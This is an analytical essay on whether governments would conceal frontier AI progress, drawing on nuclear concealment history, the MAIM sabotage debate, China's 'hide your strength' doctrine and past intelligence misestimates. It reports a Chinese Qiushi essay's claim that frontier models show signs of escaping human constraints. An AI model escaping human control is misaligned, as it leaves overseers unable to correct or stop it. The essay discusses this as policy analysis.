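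A state's choice of technology greatly affected how easily it could hide its programme. A reactor has a recognisable shape and needs cooling water, which Syria had to disguise. Centrifuges fit into an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. Countries may also legally enrich uranium for power stations, which provides cover for a weapons programme.

Turning nuclear material into a bomb is easier to hide than producing the material. The Washington Institute's *Still Not Bomb-Proof* (1996) argued that weapons work requires few people and small, inconspicuous sites, so Iraq might build a bomb despite sanctions and inspections if it could buy the material abroad. The reasoning was sound, but Duelfer later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Because a weapons project could be so small, an inspection that finds nothing does little to reassure a worried government.

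A small staff helps to keep a secret, but Iraq's experience suggests it is not essential. Thousands of people worked on its nuclear programme in the 1980s without revealing its full extent, probably because the government punished disloyalty brutally.

Aerial and satellite images helped to expose Dimona, Natanz and the Kalahari test site. They work best when analysts already know where to look or what a suspicious building looks like. Even at Tuwaitha, a well-known site, they missed much of what Iraq was doing.

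Insiders supplied some of the best information and some of the worst. Vanunu's photographs were genuine. Kamel's flight to Jordan in 1995 prompted Iraq to reveal a great deal about its earlier weapons programmes. He also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this had little effect on later estimates. Before the 2003 war, American analysts gave weight to an Iraqi exile known as Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories.

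Buying equipment abroad creates records that a government cannot control, and suppliers may talk. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Iraq's German purchases in the late 1980s brought it much closer to a bomb. They attracted some attention, but foreign governments did not grasp how far the programme had advanced.

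## The threat of attack on AI projects as a reason for secrecy

Iraq and Syria hid nuclear work partly because they feared someone would bomb it. A government with a leading AI project has the same reason for secrecy only if it thinks a rival might attack the project. The rival could bomb it, launch a cyberattack, sabotage it through an insider or assassinate its researchers.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

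In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think a country with sole access to superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival would trust it not to use them.

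A state leading in AI cannot credibly promise to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, which is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but nobody could punish a state that had a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader could bind itself to such a promise, its rivals would probably accept it rather than risk a nuclear war by attacking its AI projects.

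In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small lead could become a large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see the project, judge how close it is to dominance, and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that rivals could stop it. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

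*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Other critics add that a state loses its project whether it gives up voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the state down, because it would have to divert money from research to defences.

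### Why the threat rewards hiding

A threat of sabotage can deter only progress that a rival can see, so it gives a state a reason to hide its progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He suggests that China might spread false information to make the United States think China was further behind than it was. This would undermine MAIM, but it would be rational for China because it would make sabotage less likely.

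Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI programme to observe, but Arnold considers them an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

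Suppose that 5 out of every 100 large AI projects are close to giving their owners dominance. An intelligence agency correctly flags 80 per cent of those, but also flags 20 per cent of the 95 harmless ones. It will flag 4 of the dangerous projects, miss the fifth, and flag 19 harmless ones. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong more than four times out of five. The owner of a harmless project would want to prove that it was harmless, while a state close to dominance would want its project to look like an ordinary cloud service.

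Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That seems right, since intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. But MAIM would make the threat of sabotage more explicit and credible, which would strengthen the incentive to hide.

They propose to offset this with inspections and other ways of verifying what a data centre is doing. They also argue that a state which fortified its projects and refused to be transparent would reveal its hostile intentions. This argument applies to a fortified data centre or a refused inspection, but not to a new training method that the rival doesn't know exists.

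The comparison with Iran also partly counts against them. The strikes of June 2025, like the Osirak raid, reduced what inspectors could see. If sabotage had the same effect on AI, each attack would make the next judgement harder.

Hiding a project can also expose it to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that rivals who can spy on a project may steal enough to keep up with it, while rivals who cannot may attack it instead. Very strict security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

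### Whether one nuclear power would attack another

Debs and Monteiro's model implies that a visible and vulnerable project may still be safe if a rival would be worse off attacking it than letting it succeed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how much a nuclear power would have to fear from a rival's AI.

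Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To do so, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

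Fearon also points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the much stronger United States has not forced it to give them up. If a large lead in AI is similarly hard to turn into power over a nuclear state, rivals have less reason to attack the leading state, which then has less reason to hide its capabilities.

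This is a strong argument against the idea that AI would soon let one nuclear power conquer another, but it is less reassuring about smaller losses. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattacks could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while. He admits that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

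Even if Fearon is right, governments might attack because they believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. But he thinks leaders who fear a rival's AI may still decide against attacking, as leaders usually do when a major war is likely to bring heavy losses. China might even prefer to let an American project go ahead, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

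Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more worried. He warns that if a state thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, whereas the balance in AI might change within weeks or months. He and Mueller disagree partly about timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply. Mueller did not expect AI of roughly this kind before the 2030s, and thought armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

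*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, doubts that China and the United States would go to war over AI, with an important exception. If either country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, it might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The paper suggests that the growing role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this process. If so, its doubts about war may not hold for long.

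A rival might also hope to keep an attack limited. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state facing permanent insecurity might risk a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres, expecting the other side not to respond with nuclear weapons. It cites a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of what real governments would do, because players do not face the consequences of their decisions.

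Covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing. It costs little, and threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. But Mueller notes that an attack small enough to conceal may do less damage.

### Announcing, staying silent or understating

Mueller lists concealment as one way to defend a project and transparency as one way to reassure a rival, and warns that a state cannot get the full benefit of both. The leading state's best choice depends on what its rival already believes.

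Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader's project gave the leader dominance. By attacking, the rival would certainly stop the project but would lose 40. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of leading to dominance. It initially puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the leader's choice changes this estimate as follows.

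| What the leader does | Rival's estimate | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| Announces its progress | 70% | Attacks |
| Stays silent | 30% | Waits |
| Understates its progress and is believed | 15% | Waits |
| Understates its progress and is found out | 75% | Attacks |

A state whose AI project is under threat of attack is safest saying nothing about its capabilities. Announcing them provokes an attack, and understating them risks exposure for no benefit, since the rival would not have attacked without an announcement.

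If the rival's spies had already raised its estimate to 50 per cent, silence would lead to an attack. Understating would then be the leader's best option, even if it would probably fail. The rival would have little reason to believe a simple denial, so the leader would have to change what the rival could observe, perhaps by releasing only its weaker models. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that the United States could mislead China for long in this way, because a project to build superintelligence would leave traces in energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities.

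The leader could safely announce its progress if the rival held any of several beliefs. If the rival thought that an attack might lead to nuclear war and put the cost of attacking at 90, even an estimate of 75 per cent would not justify an attack. If it thought sabotage had only an even chance of working, it would attack only if its estimate were above 80 per cent. And if it agreed with Fearon that AI could not give anyone dominance over a nuclear power, an announcement might raise its estimate to only 10 per cent. In each case the leader could try to use its apparent strength to bargain or deter, although a rival that did not believe such dominance was possible would probably concede less.

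A rival that expected to catch up by copying might estimate its loss at only 20, less than it would lose by attacking. The leader could then safely reveal how capable its models were, but would still want to protect its methods from theft.

The example assumes that the rival has to decide immediately. If the rival expects clearer warning later, it may wait even when its estimate is above 40 per cent. The speed of an intelligence recursion therefore matters. Hendrycks and Khoja report a critic's argument that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. A leader has more reason to hide early signs of a breakthrough if its rival expects one to come suddenly.

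There is little public evidence that the United States or China is hiding AI projects for fear of attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Major American companies openly say they want to build AI that matches or surpasses people, and leading Chinese companies publish models that anyone can examine. A well-hidden project would probably not show up in public evidence, but this openness suggests that fear of attack does not yet determine what most developers reveal.

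Mueller advises a government that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential to an insecure rival. He recognises that Washington can do little to prevent such overselling, because companies and individuals have a louder voice and want to attract investment. *The Manhattan Trap* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials might take such statements as evidence of American intentions, even if the US government had never said anything similar.

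## China's policy of hiding strength, from Deng to the AI race

Foreign officials often interpret China's behaviour through *tao guang yang hui*, a phrase they attribute to Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. It is usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". If it describes a plan to deceive rivals until China is strong enough to confront them, other governments should suspect that Chinese AI is better than it looks. If it is only advice to avoid boasting and needless quarrels, Chinese modesty is much weaker evidence of hidden capabilities.

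### Deng's advice and its translations

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and Western governments responded with sanctions. Communist governments then fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Deng told his colleagues to observe calmly, secure China's position and respond with composure. In 1992 he added that China would gain influence if it first worked for some years without drawing attention to itself. In the late 1990s his successor, Jiang Zemin, put these ideas into a formula that placed *tao guang yang hui* just before a call to "do something worthwhile".

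The formula *tao guang yang hui* may have been aimed as much at Chinese hardliners as at foreigners. The foreign ministry began to stress it in about 1996, apparently to restrain the armed forces, which had just fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. If so, the ministry had reason to urge modesty whether or not it hoped to mislead anyone abroad. The formula may never have been formal policy.

Chinese diplomats have long complained about the translation of Deng's phrase. The retired diplomat Yang Wenchang recalled that an American counterpart once asked him when China would bring out the sword it was hiding under the table. *Diplomatic words of wisdom* (Yang, 2011) translates the phrase literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". Yang traced its first half to a sixth-century prince's description of sages who withdrew from public life, and its second half to Song dynasty writing about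 self-cultivation. He argued that the advice applies in good times as well as bad, and that Deng therefore never meant it as a temporary show of weakness.

Chen, a Taiwanese political scientist, notes that the US Defense Department's version of the formula replaced "doing something worthwhile" with "never claim leadership". This removed the instruction for officials to act in the meantime and made the formula sound more like waiting. English versions of an article by the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong also differ. In one, he describes Chinese diplomacy as moving on from "keeping a low profile" (Yan (2017), in *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*). In the version published by the state broadcaster CGTN, the phrase is "hiding its capabilities and biding its time".

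Doshi (2021) concludes in *The long game*, from a large collection of Communist Party documents, that the modesty of China's leaders depended on how strong they thought the United States was. Party leaders tied the guideline to the "international balance of forces", which Doshi reads as a polite way of referring to the gap between Chinese and American power. Asking whether their modesty depended on this gap is more useful than tracing the idiom's history, which cannot settle what they meant by it. Deng's 1992 remark also fits Doshi's reading better than Yang's, because it presents quiet work as a route to later influence.

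But a state can wait without hiding its weapons. In Doshi's account, China put off buying aircraft carriers in the 1990s because they would have been vulnerable to American attack and would have unsettled its neighbours. It built mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. China was choosing forces that alarmed other countries less, rather than secretly building alarming ones. If it was hiding anything, it was mainly what it intended to do once it was stronger. Fearon's commitment problem gives a rising state a reason to hide such intentions.

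### When China stopped keeping a low profile

After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese scholars argued openly about whether the policy was out of date. Yan, in *How Assertive Should a Great Power Be?*, described two opposing schools, one of which wanted China to be much bolder. Chen and Wang predicted in *Lying Low No More?* (2011) that China would keep the policy but probably modify it.

President Hu Jintao had already modified the wording in July 2009, when he told China's ambassadors to keep a low profile and also to "actively" accomplish something. Doshi treats the new adverb as the start of a second strategy, in which China set out to build its own regional order because it was convinced that the financial crisis had weakened the United States. Yang quoted the same speech as evidence that the old guideline still applied.

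Some American observers thought China's behaviour had changed more than its language. Paal (2010) wrote that a visiting Chinese official had told people in Washington to ignore China's media and listen to its leaders. He wrote that American policymakers had tried to follow this advice for two years, but that China's actions matched nationalist opinion more often than its leaders' reassurances suggested.

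Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, doubted that China's diplomacy had changed much. He defined assertive diplomacy as an explicit threat to impose higher costs than before, and found plenty of it in earlier years. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for example, 165 of the 447 reports on it in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called American or NATO behaviour barbaric.

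Johnston then examined seven episodes that commentators had cited as evidence of a new approach. At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, China refused binding limits and strict foreign verification, as it had since the early 1990s. In January 2010 it threatened to punish American companies that sold arms to Taiwan. That threat was new, but three years later there was no sign that China had carried it out. Johnston found more assertive words and actions only in maritime disputes.

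One reply, *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), objected that his definition was too narrow. The objection seems right, since a country can send more ships into disputed waters without explicitly threatening anyone.

Johnston and Doshi disagree most directly about what Chinese leaders believed. Johnston found no evidence that Hu and his closest foreign policy advisers thought power had shifted decisively. He pointed out that in December 2010 they authorised an essay by Dai Bingguo, the senior official for foreign affairs, which reaffirmed Deng's approach. Doshi had access to more party documents, but he also knew how China had behaved in the following decade, and this may have led him to read the 2009 texts as more decisive than they were. Both could be partly right, because a 2009 decision to build a larger navy would have had little visible effect in 2010, the year Johnston studied.

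The change was much clearer under Xi Jinping. In October 2013, at a conference on relations with neighbouring countries, he called for "striving for achievement" (*fen fa you wei*). In *The Significance of Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream" for Chinese Foreign Policy*, Sørensen (2015) notes that Xi also presented China as a great power, whereas earlier leaders had preferred to call it a developing country. In *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement*, Yan (2014) welcomed the new approach and argued that China's foreign relations had improved since 2012. Poh and Li more cautiously judged that policy was still in transition during Xi's first term. By the time Stevens (2025) published *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, it was common to say that Xi had replaced "keeping a low profile" with "striving for achievement".

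Doshi thinks China became assertive because of a party consensus that Xi inherited, not because of Xi's personality, as is popularly believed. If the policy follows the party's view of American power, China should become quieter again wherever the United States can still hurt it. Something like this happened in 2020, when the United States closed China's consulate in Houston. Kelly's *China and the Rules-based order* describes a debate inside China that summer about going back to "hiding and biding".

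### Public ambition in AI

China has been open about its aims in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government trying to hide its progress would probably not have published such a target. American officials took notice, and Lin (2026) observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

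However, the plan expressed ambition rather than claiming strength. In it, Beijing admitted that China was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The main readers were probably local officials and companies, whom Beijing wanted to invest in AI. Beijing had to publish the goal to reach them, and it seems to have accepted that foreigners would read it too.

Chinese companies display actual capability when they publish open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, because anyone can test the models. The companies have good commercial reasons to publish. A little-known developer can win foreign users who would not trust its servers, and it can use other people's improvements for free. Publication therefore does not show that the government wants to look strong, but it does suggest that the government has not imposed a general policy of hiding capability.

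Military parades are a more deliberate display. On 3 September 2025, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un beside him, Xi reviewed a parade in Beijing that included uncrewed combat aircraft, large undersea drones and robotic ground vehicles. The parade marked 80 years since Japan's defeat, so it also served patriotic purposes at home. It could show that the vehicles existed but not how well their software worked, so a government could use such a parade to exaggerate its military AI.

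*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) points out that China also wants a larger part in writing international rules for AI, which is hard to reconcile with never claiming leadership. China has therefore largely given up keeping a low profile on its aims, models and diplomacy. The evidence that it has gone quiet again mostly concerns chips and manufacturing, where American restrictions can harm it most.

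### The disappearance of "Made in China 2025"

In May 2015 the Chinese government launched "Made in China 2025", a plan to upgrade ten industries, including information technology, robotics and aircraft. One of its aims was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. The Trump administration cited the plan repeatedly in 2018 to justify tariffs on Chinese goods.

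In 2018, Chinese officials stopped talking about the industrial plan "Made in China 2025". Reuters reported that June that Xinhua, the state news agency, had used the phrase more than 140 times in the first five months of the year and then dropped it. In March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang left the plan out of his annual report to the legislature for the first time since introducing it there in 2015.

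The policy itself continued. In October 2019 the government set up a second national chip fund, worth about 204 billion yuan ($29 billion), and in 2024 it registered a third, larger one. Judging by the timing, officials very likely dropped the slogan to avoid provoking Washington. Dropping it is the best evidence in the technology record for a return to *tao guang yang hui*, but it hid very little because the original plan and the size of the new funds were public.

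Domestic criticism probably contributed to the new modesty. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and ZTE almost collapsed. Chinese commentators began to complain that official boasting had concealed how much the country depended on foreign parts. That August, Tsinghua University alumni called on the university to dismiss Hu Angang, an economist there who had claimed that China had already overtaken the United States in technology. The following March, Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, called "Made in China 2025" a waste of taxpayers' money. Some of the modesty may therefore have made China's public image more accurate by correcting earlier exaggeration.

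### Unlisted supercomputers

The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using a standard test that owners run voluntarily and whose results they choose to submit. China had 219 systems on the list in June 2019, more than any other country, and 47 in June 2025.

By 2021 China reportedly had two machines capable of a billion billion calculations per second, a new Sunway system and Tianhe-3, but its supercomputing centres submitted neither to the TOP500 ranking. An American machine, Frontier, took first place in May 2022 as the first on the list to reach that speed. Anyone relying on the ranking would have concluded that the United States had reached it before China.

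Sanctions explain China's silence about its supercomputers at least as well as a wish to deceive. The United States restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing companies and institutes in June 2019, and to seven more organisations in April 2021. An entry in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers describes a machine's processors, and could help American officials work out who designed and manufactured them. The owners therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the government did not care how fast foreigners thought the machines were.

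Chinese scientists also continued to publish papers about the machines. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation run on the new Sunway system. Jack Dongarra, one of the founders of the Top500, has said that such papers gave specialists a general idea of what the unlisted machines could do. A government determined to hide the machines' speed would probably have stopped its scientists from competing for the prize.

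Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is hiding its computing power as a matter of policy. Such a policy would keep its machines off the list 90 per cent of the time, but fear of sanctions alone would keep them off 80 per cent of the time. Their absence should therefore raise the analyst's estimate only to about 33 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever another motive would have produced nearly the same behaviour.

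### Huawei's modesty in 2025

Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. On 10 June 2025 the *People's Daily* published a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. He said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones. He added that Huawei could partly make up for this with better mathematics and by connecting many chips together.

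Ren had an obvious reason to play down the chips. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London that day, and four weeks earlier the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If Washington thought the chips were poor, it might worry less about them, but it might also conclude that its export controls were working and keep them.

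Ren's claim about the gap is a doubtful example of hiding strength because it was roughly accurate. Nvidia's newest chips were individually well ahead of Huawei's. Ren also told Chinese readers that they did not need to worry about the chip problem, so the party's newspaper was reassuring the public as well as sounding modest to foreigners.

The modesty did not last long either. On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, announced a schedule of new Ascend chips up to 2028 and said that computing systems built from them would be the most powerful in the world. Huawei had previously said little about its chip plans, but it now had to look strong to persuade Chinese customers to commit to its products instead of Nvidia's. Its need to address different audiences explains the change in tone over three months better than a national policy of concealment does.

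### Travel limits and the draft export controls

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. They believed this had happened in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports.

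These reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are correct, secrecy was one of the authorities' motives, but the same restrictions would also help keep skilled people from moving abroad. The secrecy may have been meant to protect methods rather than hide capabilities, since the quality of DeepSeek's published models was already known.

The commerce ministry's draft export controls make a similar distinction. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. *MOFCOM's New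 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies exporting the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

Under these rules, foreigners could still measure how good many Chinese models are, but would find it harder to learn how to build them. A state that wanted to look weak would have done almost the opposite. Other governments can also see from the list which technologies Beijing considers valuable.

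The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. China probably also wants bargaining power. Its controls on rare earths gave it considerable leverage over the United States in 2025, and a power to block AI exports might do the same while also protecting Chinese companies from foreign copying.

The part of the draft most relevant to concealment would put future open-source exports through a simplified licensing process, which could give officials a say before a company publishes a model. If officials approved weaker models and held back the strongest, released models would become a worse guide to China's capabilities. The draft alone does not show that they plan to do this.

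### Beijing's other priorities and the *Qiushi* essay

Some of what looks like modesty may reflect different priorities. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with spreading AI through the domestic economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of China's AI development to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policies. A government that cares mostly about adoption has less reason to boast about having the best model, and its silence about superintelligence may mean that it is working on something else.

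In November 2026, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

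A suspicious reader could see the essay as a tactic. A country that is behind benefits if fear of losing control of AI persuades the leading country to slow down, and a country that was secretly ahead might also want its rival to pause. The essay appeared the same month that Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen, so it may have prepared party members for an agreement.

*Qiushi* is an odd place for a message meant mainly to deceive Americans. Its readers are largely party officials, who treat its articles as guidance, and a false alarm could lead them to hold back China's own laboratories. American researchers have published similar warnings, so the essay could be based on public evidence. Genuine concern, combined with the party's usual wish to control powerful technology, seems a more likely explanation than deception. The essay does not reveal how capable China's unreleased models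 are, since either Chinese or American models could have prompted the warning.

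## How far intelligence estimates of rival technology have missed

Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' technology, sometimes in the same decade and about the same country. Governments therefore cannot correct the estimates by marking them all down.

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared declassified American estimates with the forces the Soviet Union built. The table combines his bomber and missile figures with other well-known misses.

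| Subject | Estimate and date | What later emerged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | June 1942: possible in 1943 | No bomb or working reactor by May 1945 | At least two years too early |
| First Soviet atomic test | 1949: most likely in 1953 | August 1949 | Four years too late |
| Soviet heavy bombers | 1955–57: 700–800 expected | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | About five times too high |
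| Soviet medium bombers | 1954–57: about 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Half the true number or less |
| Soviet medium-range missile launchers | February 1960: 250 by mid-1961, then level | 709 by 1964 | About a third of the true number |
| Soviet ICBM launchers | October 1964: 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | About half the true number at best |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1970s and 1980s: a limited programme suspected | Tens of thousands of staff | Scale missed for about 15 years |
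| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1983: might come to dominate computing | Ended in 1992 with little commercial use | Much too high |
| Iraqi nuclear sites | January 1991: 2 on the target list | More than 20 | About ten times too low |

### How some of the misses came about

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the American work on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs the following year. This was a worst case, which assumed equal knowledge because Compton had little evidence either way. At about that time German officials were deciding against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2005) calls the American fear "real, if short-lived". In November 1944 an American team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

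The United States then did much worse at estimating Soviet progress. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recalls that the intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected it to take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The CIA repeated the 1953 date in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Soviet secrecy and the spies who had passed American designs to Moscow contributed to the error, but Groves had also convinced himself that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes the historian Vince Houghton's explanation that Groves had centralised the intelligence effort against Germany and nobody did the same for the Soviet Union.

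Deception mattered most for biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer but worked on weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected the truth about the outbreak but did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

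Estimates of Iraq's nuclear program were wrong partly because Iraq had hidden its sites and partly because analysts had failed to look for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then dropped them as inefficient, so few people expected another country to choose them. The table's figures for Iraq come from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of its own campaign.

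In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and handle ordinary language. It published its aims and invited foreigners to its conferences. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. The United States and Britain started large computing programmes partly in response. Japan's project produced some respectable research, but its specialised machines could not compete with ordinary computers, which were improving quickly. Foreign observers had treated Japan's published goals as a forecast. Feigenbaum had also co-founded companies that sold the kind of AI he was urging America to fund, though he may well have believed his warning.

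### Studies that count many estimates

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often agencies err, because estimates that were about right get less attention. A few scholars have therefore scored large numbers of estimates for accuracy.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the common belief that Pentagon exaggeration was driving the arms race. He took 51 official American forecasts, most from the 1960s, of how many ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and compared them with the later counts. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and even the top was too high only nine times.

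Wohlstetter's result depends on where he started and what he counted. The forecasts he examined begin after the missile gap, when the error had run the other way, and they concern numbers of launchers and aircraft. According to Garthoff, American estimates in the late 1960s raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. By the time a treaty limited each side to 100, the Soviet Union had deployed them only around Moscow. In the 1970s, analysts could count Soviet ICBMs fairly well but overrated what the missiles could do. Pavel Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy American missiles in their silos, which was a major worry of that decade.

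Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compared a longer series of about 300 Top Secret estimates of Soviet strategic weapons with figures that independent researchers compiled after the Cold War. The estimates were too high under Eisenhower, too low under Johnson and mostly too high from Nixon's presidency onwards. They were higher relative to the true figures under more hawkish presidents. Latham measured hawkishness partly from speeches the presidents made before they received any secret briefings, so the estimates could not have influenced those speeches.

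Latham suspects that analysts protected their careers by telling presidents what they already believed. Only the president and a few senior officials saw these reports, so the analysts were probably not trying to help win over Congress. The 300 observations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover at most eight presidents, and anything else that changed between administrations could produce the same pattern. The large overestimates of ICBM launchers that Latham finds in the 1970s are also hard to reconcile with Garthoff's account, in which the 1972 arms agreement had roughly fixed the number.

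Scholars who study nuclear programmes disagree more sharply. *Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, studies American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an earlier version, covers 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to get the bomb. It finds that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly because existing policy influenced the analysts. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that in 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among 16 countries.

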